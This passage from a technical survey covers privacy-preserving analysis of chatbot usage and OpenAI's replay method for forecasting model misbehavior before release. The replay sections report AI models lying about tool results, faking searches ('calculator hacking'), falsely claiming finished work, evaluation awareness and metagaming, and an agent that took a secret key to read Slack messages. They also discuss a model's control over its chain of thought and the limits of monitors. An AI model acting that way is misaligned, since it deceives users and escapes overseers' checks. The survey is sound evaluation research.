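Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular conversation is in the data. With δ at zero and an ε of 0.04, the published results can raise their confidence to at most 51%. The maximum is 73% for an ε of 1 and more than 99% for an ε of 5. These are worst cases, and a real attacker will usually learn less. The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, while the Imperial College test covered one team, one release and two weeks.

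To meet the privacy guarantee, software adds random noise to each count before publishing it. If each conversation belongs to one category, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε conversations, or 14 when ε is 0.1. In a sample of 250,000, a category with 1% of use has about 2,500 conversations. Random sampling already gives that count a standard deviation of about 50, so the privacy noise makes almost no difference. But for a category with 20 conversations, noise of 14 makes the count nearly useless.

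Category names need protection too, because a name that fits only one user's conversation could reveal that person. Software therefore publishes a name only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, a Google method, use the threshold

τ = 1 + σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 10 and δ at one in a million, a category needs a noisy count of about 49. Now suppose that an analyst wants ten attributes, such as task and language, each divided into three levels of detail. The software has to split the same budget 30 ways, and the threshold rises to about 300. In a sample of 250,000, any category with a share much below 0.12% would probably disappear. Detail costs privacy budget even when each individual question is harmless.

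### Google's private methods

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to the whole process of clustering and describing conversations. Like Clio, it starts with summaries and embeddings, but it finds the cluster centers with a private version of k-means and drops clusters whose size is too small after noise is added. For each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the description from only the most common keywords. This model never receives the conversations, so the privacy guarantee holds even if it doesn't follow its instructions.

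Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and compared the topics in its summaries with those from a simplified version of Clio.

| Budget for clustering | Budget for keywords | Overlap in topics (1 = complete) |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No privacy | 0.907 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the largest budget to about 300 at the smallest. With a small budget, the private version of k-means puts many centers where there are no conversations. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had vanished, so a tester would not know which strata were missing. Even the last row is not very private, because the software spends more budget on cluster sizes and on choosing the keyword list, for a total of 5.

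When a language model compared individual summaries, it chose Urania's over the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of cases, perhaps because Urania's were more concise. This matters little for an operational profile, which depends more on a full list of categories and the correct share for each than on well-written descriptions.

The privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to each user. For a user with 25 conversations in the data, the effective ε can be 25 times as large, so a budget of 0.04 becomes 1. Liu and colleagues leave protecting a user's whole history to future work.

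Google has used Urania on real traffic. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM ...*, analyzed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. The total privacy budget (ε) was at most 0.04, with δ at zero. Random sampling probably explains the small budget. If each conversation has a 1% chance of entering the sample, an analysis with an ε of 1.6 on the sample has an ε of about 0.04 on the full set.

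The study produced about 800 clusters after dropping those with fewer than 50 conversations. The researchers could not check the labels by reading conversations, and the paper describes the results as "directional". They had also removed conversations that fitted none of their categories, and kept recreational clusters only if they matched trends reported in the press or on social media. The clusters describe several kinds of use in detail but are not a full profile of what people do with the image tools. Urania also analyzed only text, so it would miss most of the request when a user uploads two pictures and types "make this look like this".

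Two methods from October 2026 are designed to lose less detail. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, does not use embeddings. A model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation, and software releases the common keywords with noisy counts. A second prompt turns those keywords into a list of topics, and a third assigns each summary to a topic. The process repeats within each topic. With a small privacy budget, fewer keywords are released and the topics become broader, whereas Urania's clusters become somewhat random. If no keywords are released, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge.

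In tests on six public text collections, judges matched documents to Calliope's descriptions better than to Urania's. The collections included banking questions, film reviews and news articles, but no conversations with chatbots. Calliope also costs more, because a model has to reread each summary at every level. Cohen and colleagues estimate that processing a collection of about a million short requests would cost $175 with Calliope and $40 with Urania.

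The other new method, SHIP, starts from the questions analysts want to answer. A model identifies the attributes needed to answer them, such as topic or language, and sorts every conversation by each attribute. Some categories come from the data, and others come from the model's general knowledge, which restores plausible categories that fell below the threshold. The software then publishes an artificial table that has roughly the same statistics as the original, but none of its rows describes a real conversation.

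The table shows how attributes occur together, which separate counts don't. Fone Follower's engineers needed this information because pager owners answered fewer calls without a page than other subscribers did. Similarly, someone testing an AI model might need to know how often people ask medical questions in Hindi, which can't be worked out from the overall shares of medical questions and of Hindi.

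Chen and colleagues tested several private methods by having a model answer factual questions about WildChat from the published output alone.

| Method | Correct at ε = 1 | Correct at ε = 5 | Correct at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIP | 63.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| One level of categories, found in the data | 45.3% | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| One level of categories, fixed in advance | 35.0% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
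| Urania | 6.0% | 7.3% | 7.0% |

SHIP had an advantage because Chen and colleagues designed it for this task and used a similar three-level hierarchy in their reference answers. Urania's designers meant it for exploring themes, not for answering numerical questions. None of the methods improved much with a larger privacy budget, so noise was probably not the main source of error. The choice of categories and how the model sorted conversations into them may matter more.

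In a test with artificial conversations that moved between several topics, SHIP recovered the short sequences but lost the long ones, even with ε at 10. Each long sequence was too rare to pass the threshold, although its topics were common. A Markov usage model whose states record a long history would have the same problem, while a model that needs only the counts of single transitions would be less affected.

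### From categories to tests

All of these methods remove rare uses, either by a minimum cluster size or by a threshold on noisy counts. A use that makes up one in 10,000 conversations would appear in about 25 of a sample of 250,000, so with a minimum cluster size of 50 conversations it would disappear or be merged into another cluster. One such use hardly affects the overall failure rate, but 400 of them would make up 4% of traffic. If a tester has no tests for that 4%, the upper limit on the failure rate in use can't fall below 4%.

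A larger sample of 2.5 million conversations would contain about 250 of each of those uses, enough to pass the minimum if it stays at 50. With differential privacy, the noise also stays the same size as the sample grows, so rare categories become easier to publish with the same privacy budget. A provider has enough traffic for this, but the cost of reading the conversations grows with the sample.

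The labeling model can also create differences in the results that aren't in the traffic. Anthropic plans to use its latest Claude models in Clio as they are released. If a new model labels some requests "legal guidance" that the old one labeled "document editing", the measured share of legal use will rise even if users have changed nothing. A provider can check for this by having both models label the same old sample and comparing the shares.

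Even accurate usage shares give a tester only a weight for each kind of request, not the requests themselves. The cluster title "Refining Logos and Visual Identity with Text and Color Edits", from the Gemini study, doesn't include the uploaded logo, the user's wording or any earlier attempts that the user disliked. Requests that an outside tester writes to fit the title may be clearer and shorter than those of real users. The provider can instead test on the original conversations and have a model grade the responses, so that people see only the totals.

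## Replaying recorded conversations through an unreleased model

A provider that keeps its users' conversations can run a usage test on a model before releasing it. OpenAI's researchers do this with deployment simulation, in which the unreleased model responds to prefixes of recorded conversations.

Three of the researchers, Williams, Raymond and Carroll, published a forerunner, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. The full study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, followed in June 2026 and was last revised in July. It refines the blog post's categories of misalignment, which include lying to users about what a tool returned, and compares the forecasts with what happened after release.

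### The procedure

The method has six steps.

1. **Sample.** The researchers choose user messages at random from recent traffic and keep the prefix that ends with each one.
2. **Regenerate.** The unreleased model writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the live service as closely as possible.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the researchers' list.
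4. **Freeze the graders.** The researchers add any important new kinds to the list, write a grading prompt for each, and then stop changing the prompts.
5. **Forecast.** The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast for the released model.
6. **Check.** After release, the researchers run the same graders on a sample of the new model's real replies.

The paper writes X → Y for model X answering prefixes from the traffic of model Y. In the replay 5.4 → 5.2, for example, GPT-5.4 answers messages that people sent to GPT-5.2. If r is the rate of some misbehavior, the forecast is

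r(5.4) ≈ r(5.4 → 5.2)

This holds only if the replay environment works like the live service and people have much the same conversations with the new model as with the old one.

The graders are instances of GPT-5 Thinking, and they judge only the last reply. Because the same graders produce both the forecast and the outcome, the check compares rates of flagged replies, which may differ from the rate of misbehavior. Suppose a misbehavior occurs in 5 replies per 100,000 and the graders also wrongly flag 10 harmless ones. The forecast and outcome will then agree at about 15 per 100,000, although two thirds of the flags are false. If the true rate doubles, the flagged rate rises only from 15 to 20. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors.

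### Replies, conversations and tasks

The study reports failures per 100,000 replies and samples user messages uniformly, so long conversations count for more. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI instead samples conversations uniformly and regenerates the last reply in each.

The choice can change the result severalfold. Suppose again that 90% of a chatbot's conversations have two replies and 10% have 18, and that replies fail 1 time in 10,000 in the short conversations and 10 times in 10,000 in the long ones.

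| What the tester draws | What the rate measures | Failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply, all equally likely | Share of replies that fail | 5.5 |
| A conversation, then one of its replies at random | Share of replies that fail, with every conversation counting equally | 1.9 |
| A whole conversation | Share of conversations with at least one failure | 19.6 |

The last figure assumes that failures are independent. All three figures are correct, but a developer who forecasts one and measures another after release will see a forecast error that the model didn't cause. Always choosing the last reply adds another problem, because people stop when they are satisfied or give up, and neither moment is typical of the conversation.

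Replaying single replies can't supply the third figure directly, because the replay stops at the new model's first reply. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates of the rate per reply. But a rate per reply can mislead when the new model takes a different number of replies to finish a job. If a model takes four replies to finish a job that used to take two, and still fails once in 1,000 jobs, its failure rate per reply halves without any benefit to users.

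### Testing the forecasts on four models

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded temporary chats, OpenAI employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers who use the models through the API, and Codex, the company's coding agent. It also excluded conversations with attached files because the researchers' software could not process them. The forecasts therefore don't cover tasks such as summarizing an uploaded contract, and the check after release can't show how much that omission matters because it uses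 the same filter.

The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hateful text or help with violent crime. The other nine concern misalignment and evaluation awareness, such as the model claiming to have finished work it has not done. The table shows GPT-5.4's rates for some of the 20, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Kind of misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
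|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The best forecast here was for lying about tools, which more than tripled between the two models, as the replay had predicted. The worst, too low by a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted that this would become about six times rarer, but it became three times more common.

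Forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low for 12 of the 20 kinds and too high for seven. They were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content. The forecasts for those 11 kinds add up to 29% less than the rates in use, so a developer who relied on them would have expected a safer model than users got.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

To check whether the replays forecast misbehavior better than simpler methods, the researchers compared them with two baselines. The previous-rate baseline uses the last model's rate of misbehavior as the forecast for the new one. The Challenging Prompts baseline uses OpenAI's collection of production prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and covers only nine kinds of disallowed content.

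The researchers first tested whether each method could predict if a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common. Nine kinds of misbehavior across three releases give 27 cases. In 13 of these, the rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Method | Direction right, large changes | Direction right, smaller changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 12 of 13 | 8 of 14 |
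| Challenging Prompts | 7 of 13 | 9 of 14 |

The first column gives the counts behind the 92% and 54% mentioned earlier. On smaller changes, the two methods did about equally well. Three of the hard prompts' six misses on large changes concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the failure rate on them stayed at zero while the rate in deployment rose, fell and rose again. Nine of the 13 large changes come from releases that the researchers analyzed in retrospect. The other four concern GPT-5.4. The replays got all four right, and the hard prompts got two.

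Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. But the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so any method that separates common misbehaviors from rare ones will score well. For the 20 kinds of misbehavior in the GPT-5.4 test, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median multiplicative error is about 1.5 for both.

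The replay was closer than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The comparison almost automatically favors the replay on large changes, because repeating the old rate is then always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer doesn't know before release which kinds will change, so the overall result of 11 out of 20 is a fairer guide to whether the replay gives a better estimate.

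### The registered hypotheses and their corrections

Before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests on a public site, so that they could not choose a favorable analysis later. They predicted that deployment simulation would beat both simpler methods on a measure of surprise, the negative log-likelihood:

L = −[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies sampled after release, and K is the number the grader flagged. L is smallest when p equals K/N. For each kind of misbehavior, the researchers subtracted the simpler method's L from the replay's, and then they averaged the differences.

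They used a sign-flip test to judge whether the average difference could be due to chance. If neither method is really better, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. With nine kinds of misbehavior, there are 2⁹, or 512, possible patterns of signs. In the comparison with Challenging Prompts, 24 of the 512 patterns favored the replay at least as strongly as the observed pattern did, which gives a p-value of 24/512, or 0.047.

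The forecasts went through three versions. The researchers made the first on March 6, 2026, before release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods.

| Version | Closer than previous rate | p-value | Closer than Challenging Prompts | p-value |
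|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the replay look worse. One fixed an error in the calculation for Challenging Prompts. The other fixed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which someone had copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The researchers say the final result against Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcomes. The only forecasts made entirely before release did not significantly beat either method.

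The Challenging Prompts method was also a weak baseline for predicting rates. The researchers converted scores on hard prompts into rates in use by fitting a two-parameter line to data from three earlier models, separately for each kind of misbehavior. A line fitted to so few points can be far off. For help with nonviolent crime, it predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 11.4.

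The replay did not beat the previous rate on average, but it could still be better, because the average depends on a few common behaviors. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted heavily against the replay, lying about tools counted almost as heavily in its favor, and the other 17 kinds of behavior nearly canceled each other out. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favored the replay.

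### How rare a new misbehavior the audit can find

Unlike the simpler methods, a replay can discover a misbehavior that nobody has listed, because the new model's replies may contain something that the old model's never did. To estimate how much an audit could miss, the researchers calculated a detection threshold for their sample of GPT-5.4's real conversations. They assumed the audit would recognize any new kind of misalignment that appeared at least ten times, and that there would be at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one kind above the threshold.

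Spread over ten kinds, the 5% allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one. The threshold θ is therefore the smallest rate that satisfies

P(fewer than 10 cases in N replies at rate θ) ≤ 0.05 / 10

The number of cases of something rare follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number, N · θ. If the expected number is 20, the chance of seeing nine or fewer is 0.5%. The sample had about 700,000 conversations, so

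θ = 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0000286

or about 0.003%, one reply in 35,000. The audit found no new kind, as the researchers had predicted.

The threshold θ depends on the share of cases the audit notices. If the audit noticed only half of them and ten still had to be noticed, θ would double to one in 17,500. The calculation also assumes real conversations after release, and a replay before release may have fewer. With 200,000 prefixes, about as many conversations as the researchers had from GPT-5.2, and an audit that noticed half of all cases, the threshold would be one in 10,000.

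Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over these releases. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they report that auditing a replay would have caught it before release. They call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behavior they already knew about. The replay might have missed calculator hacking if it had first appeared in GPT-5.4. At the real rate of 35.2 per 100,000, 200,000 replies should contain about 70 cases, but at the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 they would contain only about three.

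OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives about one in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate at which replay can measure behaviors already on the list. Rarer failures need other methods.

### Where the errors come from

The calculator-hacking forecast could have failed because people used GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2, or because the replay did not behave like ChatGPT. The researchers separated the two causes after release by also having GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own traffic. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two factors:

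r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first bracket, the model and the replay environment are the same and only the prefixes differ, so the ratio measures the effect of using old conversations. In the second, the model and its traffic are the same, so the ratio measures how far the replay departs from the live service.

The factors can partly cancel. If the environment halves the measured rate and the old prefixes raise it by half, the forecast is 0.75 times the true rate. That is a multiplicative error of 1.33, smaller than the error from either factor alone (2 and 1.5).

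Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for any of the 20 kinds would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, a difference they have since removed. OpenAI considers this good news because it is easier to make a replay more realistic than to predict how usage will change.

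Old prefixes can affect the results because what people ask changes, and also because a prefix from GPT-5.2's traffic contains GPT-5.2's earlier replies, where GPT-5.4 would have written its own. A factor of 2.5 is reassuring for both effects together, but the test covered successive chat models within eight months. The researchers warn that it is weak evidence about a model that can suddenly do much more than the last one.

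Before release, a developer can't replay a new model's own conversations through it, as in the 5.4 → 5.4 replay, but it can run this test on the old model. For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer prefixes from its own conversations and compared the results with GPT-5.5's real rates. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Chance could explain most of the disallowed-content errors, but not several of the misalignment errors.

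OpenAI then compared the replays of two models with each other, rather than comparing a replay with real traffic. If the replay environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the factor cancels. In the GPT-5.4 study, for example, the replays gave harassment rates of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both far too low. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by the ratio of the replay rates gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 63.4, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.17, compared with 1.74 for the replay rate alone.

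The correction can also make a forecast worse. For help with nonviolent crime, the uncorrected forecast of 12.0 was close to the actual rate of 11.4, but the corrected forecast was 8.0. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures, the correction reduces the median error from about 1.5 to about 1.25.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while bad responses about mental health would fall by about 40% and false claims of finished work by about 30%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time. It did not adjust for testing many kinds of behavior at once, so up to one in ten unchanged kinds will appear to have changed.

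The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. A fault in the replay hid most cases in GPT-5.4, and the new result would mean little if that fault remained, but OpenAI has since changed the software.

Changing the software, however, can make earlier forecasts hard to check. For the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI made forecasts by having GPT-5.5 answer prefixes from recent GPT-5.4 conversations. By the time of the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed the procedure so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI said it would make such checks a priority for future cards. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts are improving.

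### Agents and simulated tools

Replays are hardest for agents, because the files and outside services they used may have changed since the recording. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and recreating the original environment may be impossible. Connecting an untested model to the live systems instead is dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

The researchers instead had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this tool simulator writes the result that the command would probably have returned. The researchers gave it four aids:

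- the original agent's run, so that an identical command gets an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

The original run also lets the simulator reproduce accidents, such as a service that failed to respond. These matter because models often misbehave after a tool fails unexpectedly. The original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which may happen often.

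To test realism, the researchers used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex. A GPT-5.4 judge was given the same prefix with two endings, one real and one with simulated tools, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with no aids and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The result applies to one judge. Over eight rounds, the researchers alternated between improving its instructions and the simulator's. A stronger judge might notice more. In the GPT-5.6 system card, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and mistook the replay for the real run 42% of the time. The figure is also an average, and an agent's riskiest actions may be the hardest to simulate.

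The sample included only runs for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, so work that depends heavily on outside services is probably rarer in it than in real use.

Some evidence suggests that the forecasts for agents are useful. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in a replay of its own internal traffic as in the traffic itself. A later replay forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use. Some of the prefixes for that replay came from employees' work with a nearly finished version of the same model, so the traffic did not change completely between the replay and the monitored use.

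OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for every task, and a monitor rated the severity of any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or turning off a monitoring system.

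| Rating | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 or higher | 34 tasks (0.063%) | 73 tasks (0.135%) |
| Severity 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |

Astra had 53% fewer severe flags. The counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 69% fewer, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Astra searched for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, more often than Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

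These counts depend on what the monitor can detect. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A monitor can detect data deletion from the model's actions, but it can hardly tell an honest mistake from deliberate deception without the reasoning. Some of the fall in less severe flags could therefore be because Astra's chain of thought reveals less. OpenAI describes the results as a signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

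A regenerated turn is also only part of a task. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to write a feature, then fix the tests, and finally deploy the result. Replaying only the last message shows how the new model deploys code that the old model wrote, but not whether the new model would have disabled a failing test at the second message. Replaying every message separately would catch that step, but not what happens when the new model continues from its own bad decision. Measuring a failure rate per task would require a replay from the first message to the last, with a simulated user as well as simulated tools.

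### Whether a model can tell a replay from real use

Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would with users. The June version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives percentages for three measures of it with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as a test or real use. A monitor looked for statements in the chain of thought that the model was undergoing an alignment test. Another monitor looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how graders or overseers will judge the model.

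| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal, and reward hacking means satisfying a grader without doing the task. Two further tests, of question answering and programming, scored 98.89% and 99.51% in the first column. The classifier relied mostly on obvious format clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations largely involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

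The close match between replay and real use is not very surprising, because the replayed prefixes are real conversations and, here, came from GPT-5.2's own traffic. Apart from the last reply, the classifier saw the same kind of text in both cases. A chat model could recognize a replay only from something like an outdated search result or a wrong date. The match still confirms that ordinary replays lack the clues that identify standard tests as tests.

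Replayed agentic tasks give a model more clues that it is being tested, because a simulator writes the tool results. In the replay of Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI notes that the original runs came from several models, which may partly explain the gap. It gives more weight to the test in which a judge mistook Astra's replayed runs for real ones 42.6% of the time. It also reports that metagaming was almost equally common in production and replay.

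However, even if a judge can't tell two runs apart, the agent may have noticed something odd while it worked, and its chain of thought could show this.

OpenAI checked whether evaluation awareness explained Astra's better behavior by removing every task in which either model's reasoning showed it. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This check catches only awareness that a model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra can control what appears in its chain of thought better than Sol can.

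## Published usage figures and public chat logs as substitutes

Outside evaluators, such as academics and government safety institutes, can't replay a provider's private conversations, but they have two public substitutes. Providers' usage studies give the share of real traffic in each category but no conversations to test with. Public chat logs contain whole conversations, but the people who contributed them may not use AI as most people do. An evaluator can try to take tests from the logs and weight each category by its share of traffic in the usage studies.

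### Three candidate profiles

ChatGPT has the most detailed published profile. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, OpenAI and a Harvard economist reported in 2025 on 1.58 million messages that adults on consumer plans sent between May 2024 and July 2025. OpenAI now updates the figures in a public data set called Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts. It omits enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. OpenAI's August summary, *From asking to doing* (2026), lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses. It reports that multimedia, the fastest-growing use, accounts for 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

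The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations, documents and guidance are the most common outputs, and code and technical work make up about a sixth. These figures cover the chat app and Cowork, a product for longer tasks.

Microsoft's data are older. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, sampled about 1,000 Bing Copilot conversations a day from April to September 2024, for a total of 175,061. A model assigned each conversation one of nine purposes and one of thirty subjects.

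| | ChatGPT | Claude | Bing Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the study counts | Messages | Conversations | Conversations |
| Sorted by | Topic | Output | Purpose and subject |
| Leading shares | Specific information 18.3%, editing text 10.6%, tutoring 10.2% (2025 study) | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% | Looking up facts 49%, more complex research 19%, generating text 12% (last ten days) |
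| Left out | Enterprise accounts, Codex, API | Claude Code and API, which Anthropic covers separately; API traffic through other companies | Interfaces in languages other than English |

### How far the studies disagree

The three profiles use different categories, so nobody can calculate the total variation distance between them. A few comparisons are still possible.

By mid-2025, 73% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. Claude's personal share is about 35% on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends, or about 39% over a week if every day counts equally. Anthropic counts coursework separately, while OpenAI's non-work figure may include it, which would explain part of the gap. A profile built from a few weekdays would understate Claude's personal use over the whole week.

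Code shows a similar gap. Programming was 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study. Adding mathematics and data analysis raises the figure to 7.6%, still less than half of Claude's one-sixth share. The unit of counting probably doesn't explain the gap, because counting messages would raise ChatGPT's share if coding conversations are longer than average.

To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the users, an evaluator needs to apply the same categories to several products. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did this with 142,808 conversations that people had published as links. The share of messages seeking information was 34.2% on ChatGPT, 38.3% on Google's Gemini, 42.8% on xAI's Grok and 63.3% on the AI search engine Perplexity. The classifier agreed with human labels on 82 of 100 messages, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain the wide gap between ChatGPT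 and Perplexity. But people choose which chats to publish, and they may choose differently on each platform.

WildChat, the public collection of chats with ChatGPT, allows the reverse comparison because two studies sorted it with different categories. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of step-by-step instructions, used OpenAI's categories and found 8.8% programming and 6.0% fiction. Hicke and Tomlinson used Microsoft's categories and found 14.5% programming and 21.6% creative writing among WildChat's less active users. OpenAI's scheme splits creative work into several categories, but fiction, creative ideation and role play together come to only 12.4%. Some of the remaining gap must come from the samples, since Hicke and Tomlinson dropped conversations from September 2024 onward. The choice of categories and sample can therefore change a share severalfold even within the same log.

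An evaluator should therefore use the study of the product under test and label the test cases with that study's definitions. An average of the three profiles would not describe any real group of users.

### Who contributed to the public logs

WildChat comes from two free chatbots, running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI hosted on the website Hugging Face. Users agreed to the release of their conversations. The original million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. A larger version runs to July 2025, and Yan and colleagues count 3.2 million conversations in it.

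The chatbots required no login and didn't have the usual usage limits. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people trying to get explicit or prohibited content. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, compared with 2.9% in ShareChat.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resemble the heaviest users of Bing Copilot. They compared the shares of each subject using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical. The divergence was 0.19 between WildChat and heavy Copilot users and 0.28 between WildChat and light ones. Later parts of WildChat also contain many prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation. These appear to come from programs using the free service as an API.

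Frequent users also make the log less informative than its size implies. *RAW* (2026), which measures how deployed models handle refusals, used a WildChat sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, 76% of them from repeat users. Accounting for repeat users made the standard error of its estimate 6.55 times as large, equivalent to having 1/43 as many conversations.

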